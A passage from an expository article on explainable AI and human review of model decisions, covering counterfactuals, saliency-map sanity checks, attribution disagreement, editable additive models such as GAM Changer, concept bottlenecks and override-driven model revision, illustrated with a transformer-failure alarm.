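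Some counterfactuals describe cases that do not occur. For example, "if the gas had been normal" describes a hot transformer with normal gas levels, and the utility has no record of one. Others describe possible cases but are useless to the reviewer. A younger transformer might score differently, but no one can take ten years off this one. Filtering the oil would remove the gas and lower the score to 6%, but it would not fix whatever produced the gas. Software can exclude inputs that nobody can change and combinations that appear in no record, but only if engineers specify them first.

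Counterfactuals are especially useful for review because anyone with access to the model can verify them by running it on the altered input. They also help reviewers decide what to check. In this case, a faulty thermometer would have been enough to take the transformer out of service, so an engineer who doubts the alarm should measure the oil temperature again. If the temperature is normal, the engineer has good reason to override the decision.

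However, a counterfactual shows only what would have changed the model's decision. It does not show whether the original decision was right, because the model's decision boundary may be in the wrong place. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) adds that a counterfactual can show a user why the model did not choose another option, but not why that option might be a good one.

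### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, thinks people tend to fixate on an answer once a system has recommended it, and that explaining why the answer is right may make this worse. He proposes Evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against several options and does not have to recommend one.

Miller illustrates the difference with two friends. Bluster always tells you what you should do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about software, since people may like the idea of Prudence and still want a quick answer at the end of a shift.

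In Miller's worked example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. When the doctor selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma, the system shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can view the evidence for and against the other conditions in the same way before deciding.

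With Evaluative AI, a maintenance engineer tries to work out what is wrong with the transformer, instead of judging whether the reasons in an ordinary explanation of the model's 30% are sound. The engineer might start with an internal fault, find that the gas supports it, then notice that a week of heavy load could explain the heat and examine overload next. A tool that proposes plans, such as GridOptions at TenneT, is compatible with this approach if operators can also see the evidence against each plan and test plans of their own.

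Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts think. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A system that supplies such evidence would help people with a step they tend to skip.

One way to calculate the evidence is weight of evidence, which compares how common a sign is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose gas is high in 80% of transformers with an internal fault and in 10% of the others. A high reading then multiplies the odds of a fault by eight, the ratio of the two percentages. The weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive when a sign supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it, and the weights of independent signs can be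 added together. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that applies the measure to images of skin lesions. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a similar approach on people and reported more accurate decisions, with slightly more underreliance than when people received recommendations.

Evaluative AI takes more effort than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Miller limits it to infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) includes critical infrastructure among the domains it suits. That seems right for a maintenance forecast when the operator has days to decide, but much less so when the operator has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

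The evidence also still comes from a model. Choosing which three of the seven conditions to highlight is itself an AI decision, and a busy doctor may never open the other four. Miller expects existing tools such as attributions to supply much of the evidence. An unfaithful attribution will mislead a reviewer whether the system presents it as a reason for a recommendation or as evidence for one option among several.

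### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because researchers usually have no record of the model's true reasons to compare it with. They instead test for properties that any faithful explanation should have, such as changing when the model changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests of this kind on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. A map that looks the same before and after either change cannot explain what the network learned.

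Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A radiologist could find such a map convincing because it outlines the organs, whether or not the model used them.

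The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, were no longer related to the original signs. People who judge maps by eye would probably have missed this change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures may come from the choice of pictures. If an image contains nothing but a handwritten digit, a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. For example, they put an espresso next to a baboon and trained the network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. They conclude that the test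 may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones, not that guided backpropagation is reliable.

Binder and colleagues raised a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Playing the network backward* (2026) summarises it: some of the structure of the input survives when researchers randomise a network from the top down, so the maps from before and after can look deceptively similar. The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared one method's maps before and after. The similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, which suggests the method fails the check, but between 0.45 and 0.56 on a third.

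The test is still useful for ruling out methods. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to explanations of Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and the maps collapsed once the whole network was randomized, as they should. The paper calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent how it works.

Deletion and insertion tests check the order of the scores. In a deletion test, researchers blank out the inputs in order of supposed importance and see how fast the prediction deteriorates. In an insertion test, they start with a blank case and restore the inputs in the same order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales data, and the attributions clearly beat a random order. But a ranking can easily beat a random order and still have the top two inputs the wrong way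 round. Blanking out inputs also creates the kind of unnatural case that Mase and his co-authors object to.

### Disagreement between methods

If no one can check an explanation directly, an alternative is to compare it with explanations from other methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal, while another showed it weighing against refusal.

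The data scientists interviewed minded when methods gave different top inputs, or gave them a different order or sign. They did not mind differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of them thought that scores from different methods are not comparable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also treats the scores as not comparable, since its SHAP values are in units of probability and its LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the input.

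Krishna and his co-authors then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Krishna's team also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

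*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds the same pattern in credit scoring. Across the whole dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A bank could probably rely on the two lists to show which inputs matter, but it would have less support for saying which matters most.

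Some disagreement between explanation methods is only noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* first runs each method repeatedly with different random seeds, and calls a change large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes between those runs. A reviewer can roughly check for this noise by running the same explanation several times. If the top input keeps changing, there is no point in comparing it with another method's result.

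Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, which also caused the reversal in the transformer example. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They want anyone who publishes scores to state, for instance, what the baseline was and how the method treats a missing input. An operator could see this as a single line under the chart, such as "compared with a transformer that has normal temperature and normal gas".

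Agreement between explanation methods is more informative when the methods make different assumptions. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to look more carefully before acting. It notes that agreement does not show that the relationship the model learned is correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This gives users more consistent explanations, but agreement is then a weaker sign of faithfulness because the developers have trained for it.

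### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved limits on what anyone can learn from the input scores of methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

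Suppose a model's only input is oil temperature, and it gives a risk of 30% at today's 90°C and 2% at a baseline of 60°C. Completeness requires temperature's score to be 28, whether the risk is still rising at 90°C or peaked at 85°C and is now falling. An engineer who takes the score to mean "hotter is riskier" could be wrong, and couldn't tell from the score.

Bilodeau and his co-authors showed that this holds generally for models as flexible as neural networks. For any two ways a model's output might respond to a small change in an input, such as rising or falling, there are models that respond in each way but for which the input receives exactly the same score. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee to do better than a coin toss at telling the two responses apart. Reviewers often want to know how a model would respond, for example whether a higher income would help a loan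 applicant or whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tables of data and three image collections. For each, they trained ten neural networks and used the scores to guess how the networks would respond to changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The networks for the tables were small, and real grid models may behave differently. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect larger networks to be easier to explain.

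Other researchers sometimes overstate the theorem. Completeness and linearity coexist in SHAP, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that they cannot. The theorem shows that scores with these two properties are the wrong tool for predicting how a complex model will respond to a change. It does not show that SHAP miscalculates anything, and for a linear model the scores are a good guide.

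Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the input and running the model. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, given a limit on how steeply its output can change. In their example, ten inputs vary by up to 5%, and about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting a change of more than 1% in the output. For one input, their formula gives a 92% chance after five runs. An engineer who doubts one thermometer can therefore get a better answer from a few runs than from any chart of scores, if the vendor allows access to the model.

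Correlated inputs cause further trouble. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that even exact Shapley scores can treat two redundant inputs unequally, which could happen with two thermometers on the same tank. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring them in groups. In the transformer example, a single score for "hot and gassy" would avoid dividing credit between two signs that the records cannot fully separate. The engineer would lose only detail that the records could not have supported.

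Caraker and his co-authors proved a related result and checked it by computer. If two inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful to the model, remain stable when developers retrain it, and put every input in order. Equally accurate models may rely on different inputs from the pair, so retraining with another random seed can reverse their order. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings describe whole models rather than single decisions, so they matter most to an engineer who approves a model and must later approve its successor.

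Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the scores, and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This is a sensible way to find out which readings matter for transformers in general, but it is less suitable for reviewing a particular alarm, because only one of those models raised it. Mase and colleagues hold that an explanation of a decision should use only the model that was deployed.

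## Models that experts can read and correct

An attribution may lead an engineer to a fault in a model, but the engineer still has to fix it. Fixing a large neural network usually means retraining all of it and checking whether the fault is gone. Other models are built so that an expert can change one part and see exactly what else changes.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

An additive model has a separate curve for each input. It reads a score off each curve and adds the scores together. For a risk *p*, the formula is

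ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*d*</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the value of input *j*, *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is its curve and β<sub>0</sub> is a starting score. The left side is the log odds, which keeps the risk between 0 and 100%. A computer learns the curves from past cases, and they can take any shape. Logistic regression, an older method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

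A transformer with neither hot oil nor high dissolved gas has a 2% risk, or a score of −3.89. High temperature alone adds 1.14 to the score, which raises the risk to 6%, and high gas alone adds 1.69, which raises it to 10%. With both signs, the score is −1.06 and the risk is 26%. The model in the earlier example gave 30%, so an additive model needs another 0.21 points when both signs are present to match it. Many additive models include such terms for pairs of inputs, and an engineer can view each one as a coloured map.

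The best-known case for these models comes from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

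A less accurate system on the same project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but those on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk abstract. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

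The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, such as retraining it without that input. They rejected the network anyway, because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They used logistic regression instead, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

Caruana's team later trained an additive model with pair terms on 14,199 of these patients. It learned the same asthma pattern and two that the original project had not noticed: lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve also revealed a problem in the records, which listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because hospitals had entered 0 for anyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

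An expert can repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average score. Editing the curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because retraining could shift part of the effect to a related input such as wheezing. The expert should still check the related curves, since the one for chronic lung disease may already contain some of the same effect.

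### Editing a model with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) on screen. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, join two points with a straight line, force it to rise steadily or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients whose scores changed. It saves every edit with a timestamp and a note, so users can undo it later.

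In one case, a physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 children. The model's risk curve dipped at body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk for children in that range.

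Other edits depended on the physician's priorities as well as medical facts. Very low blood pressure readings in the data were mostly measurement errors, but the physician raised the risk score for them because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues point out that the edit might go in the opposite direction in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

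The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. They gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and the model now classed two patients who had survived as likely to die. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, but a developer who looked only at that figure would not have learned which patients were affected or how their predictions changed.

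When seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model, they liked it but disagreed about what to edit. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of loans. Two of the five raised these applicants' scores anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant said he would have to ask finance experts first. One of the two who raised the scores also worried about careless editing: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

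An additive model can still be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms learned by current methods are often so irregular that experts cannot check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts every pair term to the shape of a simple lopsided hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with pair terms.

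### Whether readability costs accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it "a myth" that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is strongest for inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age or oil temperature. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

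Rudin describes a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City, in which algorithms using the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and trying again. Its most accurate models were simple ones. Rudin also reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

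Caruana and colleagues' results on two hospital tasks also support the claim:

| Model | Readable form? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

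The additive model with pairs came first on one task and missed first place by 0.0002 on the other. However, the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could read the few that mattered most for one patient, but no one could realistically check them all the way the team checked the pneumonia model.

Elsewhere, readable models are sometimes slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but by a limited margin. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on such data. Small gaps are compatible with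 Rudin's claim that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable.

Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more computation and expert time, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A utility could ask a vendor for this comparison even if no law requires it.

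### Distilling a controller for a power grid

Most of this evidence concerns predictions. Controlling a grid is a harder test because each action changes the conditions for the next. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tested whether a small, readable model could replace a neural network that switches substation connections to relieve overloaded lines.

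The researchers used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. First, they trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They then ran the network and recorded its actions whenever a line was above 85% of its limit. Finally, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to choose the same actions. Training a simple model to copy a complex one is called distillation. They limited the tree to 100 endpoints so that engineers could inspect it.

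The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test cases and one of the network's top three in 99.9%. The researchers then ran each controller through 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks. The tree lasted the full three weeks in 59 episodes, the network in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3. The tree's average reward was 23% higher than the network's.

The tree did better than the network it copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this was because the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, while the tree always picked the same action in the same situation. Training on stressed moments also focused the tree on decisions that mattered.

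The tree would explain the network poorly, because the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. Operators would see the wrong reasons if a utility ran the network and showed them the tree. If the utility ran the tree itself, they would see the actual tests behind each decision, but those tests could fail if the same connections occurred under a different load. In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore want independent safety checks around it.

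The result supports Rudin only weakly, because better opaque controllers exist. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested several on a version of the same grid, and the best combined a neural network with a search through possible future actions. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) included a simple rule for comparison, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and chooses the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line.

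| Controller | Readable? | Average share of the episode survived | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that the tree copied | No | 64% of three weeks | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
| Decision tree | Yes | 78% of three weeks | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
| Well-tuned neural network | No | 92% of four weeks | Zetto and colleagues |
| Neural network with search | No | 98% of four weeks | Zetto and colleagues |
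| Simulate every action | Yes | 96% of four weeks | de Mol and colleagues |

The studies used different episodes and operating rules, so small differences between their results mean little. But the tree's test doesn't look harder than the others, since a controller that did nothing lasted 1,584 steps on average there, against 847 in Zetto and colleagues' test. The tree probably performed a good deal worse than the best opaque controllers, even though it beat the one it copied.

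The simulation rule is better evidence for Rudin's argument. It came close to the best result, and an engineer can understand it in a minute and check each choice with an ordinary power-flow calculation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also treats the rule as a strong baseline. However, the rule ignores everything after the next step, and simulating every action takes a lot of computing, which would increase on a national grid.

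The rule also did badly when de Mol and colleagues disconnected lines at random, as a storm might, surviving only 7.7% of the episode. A single neural network did even worse. The best design used the simulation rule to propose an action for each substation and a trained network to choose among the proposals. An operator could check any proposal by simulation but could not see why the network chose it. In this harder test, the readable controllers that de Mol and colleagues tried performed worse than this partly readable design. The result doesn't refute Rudin, because nobody has shown that a better readable controller is impossible. But a utility choosing a controller today would face a trade-off between readability and performance.

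### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models need inputs that mean something on their own. A pixel in an X-ray doesn't, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead divides an image model into two parts. The first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint. The second uses only those concepts to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is.

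If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value and the model will recalculate the severity. Her change is only an override, but it gives developers more information than a rejected answer would. If inspectors keep correcting "rust" in a model that reads drone photographs of insulators, the part that identifies concepts needs work. If they accept all the concepts but still reject the decision, the part that uses those concepts to reach a decision is probably at fault.

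Koh and colleagues trained such models on 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, using ten concepts. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was about 0.42, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best readable version was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5%.

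In these tests of correction, the researchers simulated the radiologist by copying concept values from the dataset. They acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic because they assumed experts make no mistakes. A real radiologist may also choose the wrong concept to correct.

Corrections can even make the output worse. In one version of the X-ray model, trained with little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. One cause is concept leakage, in which the value labelled "bone spur" also carries other information that the second part of the model uses. Overwriting the value destroys that information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits leakage, and accuracy then rose steadily with each group of concepts the researchers corrected. A buyer should therefore ask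 a vendor how accurate the model is without expert help and how that changes when experts correct the concepts.

Experts also have to choose the concepts in advance and label them in the training data. If an insulator model has concepts for cracks and rust but none for birds' nests, an inspector has no concept to correct when a nest is the problem. But concept labels can reduce the amount of training data needed. One of the X-ray models matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data.

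### Training on corrected explanations

Many image models already in use have no named concepts, but an expert can still tell developers which parts of an image the model should ignore. This helps when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the expert's markings to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

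*L* = − Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *y*<sub>*nk*</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>*nk*</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*A*<sub>*nd*</sub> × ∂/∂*x*<sub>*nd*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>*nk*</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> θ<sub>*i*</sub>²

The first term penalises wrong answers. Here, *y*<sub>*nk*</sub> is 1 if *k* is the right answer for case *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>*nk*</sub> is the probability the model gives to *k*. The second term penalises wrong reasons. *A*<sub>*nd*</sub> is 1 if the expert has marked input *d* as irrelevant in case *n*, and the derivative measures how much a slight change in that input would change the model's output. If the expert has marked nothing, the second term is zero. The last term discourages large parameters θ, as in ordinary training.

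To test the method, the researchers put a small grey patch in a corner of each image in a collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the digit. In the test images, it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images returned to the level of a network trained without patches, about 96%.

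The developer has to choose λ<sub>1</sub>, the weight on the penalty for wrong reasons. Developers normally pick the setting that is most accurate on data held back from training, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method will favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms about equal in size. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, they also offer a method that trains a series of networks, penalising each for relying on what the earlier ones used. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons.

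Marking images takes expert time, but experts don't need to mark every image. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises a model's reliance on the marked inputs, both at each training case and in a region around it. This reduced shortcuts effectively with 20% of the examples marked.

In explanatory interactive learning, experts give this kind of feedback while the model is being trained. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, review ways to use explanations to teach and debug models. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners* (2018) describes an early method, CAIPI, in which the program shows a user its prediction for a case and an explanation, and the user points out anything that should not have mattered. CAIPI turns each correction into new training examples. With the digits, it could copy an image several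 times, giving the grey patch a random shade in each copy and keeping the same label, so that the patch would no longer help to predict the digit.

Penalising explanations can make them look better without changing the model's behaviour much. Using images with artificial shortcuts, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested both these penalties and the use of experts' markings to alter the training images. The penalties increased the share of the attribution that fell on the relevant part of the image by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. An engineer who checked a corrected model only by looking at new saliency maps could therefore approve it while it still used the shortcut. A better check is to change the marked part of the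 input, such as a patch, and see whether the output changes.

### From an override to a model revision

Suppose a utility's engineers cancel 20 transformer alarms in one summer because they find nothing wrong with the transformers. For each cancelled alarm, the utility needs to record the readings, the model version, the model's output, the engineer's reason and what later happened to the transformer. Without the reason, developers would not know whether the engineer had found a broken thermometer or disagreed with the model's output.

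The next step is to find out what the cases have in common. If most of them came from one faulty batch of thermometers, the utility should replace the thermometers and leave the model unchanged. If they came during a heatwave unlike anything in the training data, the utility should retrain the model with new cases. If the temperature curve has a bump that no engineer can explain, somebody can edit the curve.

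Editing one curve of an additive model doesn't change the other curves, so developers can list every past case whose score changes. Retraining a neural network may change any score. In both cases, developers should run the old and new versions on the same past cases and ask an engineer to review the decisions that differ. The utility can then run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks before acting on its output. If something goes wrong, it can restore the earlier version if it has kept a copy. GAM Changer helps with this by recording when and why each edit was made. But restoring the earlier version doesn't undo harm that the new one has already caused, such as a missed repair.

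A correction that improves a model's predictions for one group of cases can worsen them for another. While editing the sepsis model, the physician considered replacing part of the curve for breathing rate with a straight line. This would have removed some odd fluctuations, but also a flat stretch that reflected children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. The physician chose a smaller edit that kept the flat stretch.

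Testing on old cases can also make a good correction look like a mistake. Asthmatics in the pneumonia data died less often, so a model without the asthma effect will probably fit those patients slightly worse, including any held back for testing. But the records show what happened to asthmatics who received intensive care, and the hospital needs to know what would happen without it, so an expert has to keep the correction even if measured accuracy falls. A mistaken expert could use the same reasoning to dismiss good evidence, so a second expert should review any edit that lowers accuracy, and the person making the edit should write down the reason for it.

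Overrides are also a biased sample of a model's mistakes. Suppose the model scores 1,000 transformers and raises 50 alarms. Engineers inspect those 50 units and cancel 20 of the alarms. Nobody inspects the other 950, although ten of them have faults that the model missed. All 20 corrections are for scores that were too high, so a model retrained on them would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

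Inspecting a random sample of the quiet transformers would help, but 50 more inspections would have only about a 42% chance of finding any of the ten faults. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) studies a related problem, which is that the cases a program chooses to show its supervisor can give a misleading picture of how good the model is. The paper proposes that the program summarise its overall behaviour and let the supervisor choose cases that might expose a mistake. An engineer who saw that the model largely ignored a transformer's age could inspect the oldest quiet units first.

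When engineers act on an alarm, they can also distort the data used to retrain the model. If the utility replaces every transformer with high gas levels before it fails, next year's records will show that such transformers hardly ever fail. A model retrained on those records could learn that gas lowers the risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma did. To prevent this, the utility has to mark the replaced units in its records and open some of them to check whether they were failing.

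## Whether explanations help experts catch AI errors

An engineer can override an AI output, or repair the model behind it, only after noticing that something is wrong. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice. The results range from large gains to none, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### Four outcomes that studies often mix

Suppose a utility shows some of its engineers an explanation with every transformer alarm and shows the others only the alarm. It could then measure whether the engineers like the explanations, whether they understand the model better, how often they accept its correct outputs, and how often they reject its wrong ones. Any of these can improve without the others. For example, an engineer who accepts every output may like the tool and will accept all its correct outputs, but will never catch an error.

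Only agreement with correct output and rejection of wrong output show whether review works, and a single accuracy figure combines the two. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If people accept a share *a* of its correct answers, and replace a share *r* of its wrong answers with the right one, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

For an AI system that is right 95% of the time, raising *a*, the share of correct decisions that experts accept, from 90% to 95% adds 4.75 percentage points to accuracy. Raising *r*, the share of wrong decisions that they correct, from 50% to 55% adds only 0.25. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy by making experts accept the AI's decisions more often, even if they catch slightly fewer errors.

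*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. They were shown answers from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's probability for each possible panel solved 60.5% of the puzzles. The researchers calculated that automatically accepting the AI's answer whenever one panel had a much higher probability than the rest would have raised accuracy to 69.5%, but lowered the share of AI errors corrected from 37.5% to 31.2%.

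People's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 27 people answered each puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when the AI's answer appeared but rose after the explanation.

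Some studies cannot measure whether experts catch AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and clinicians

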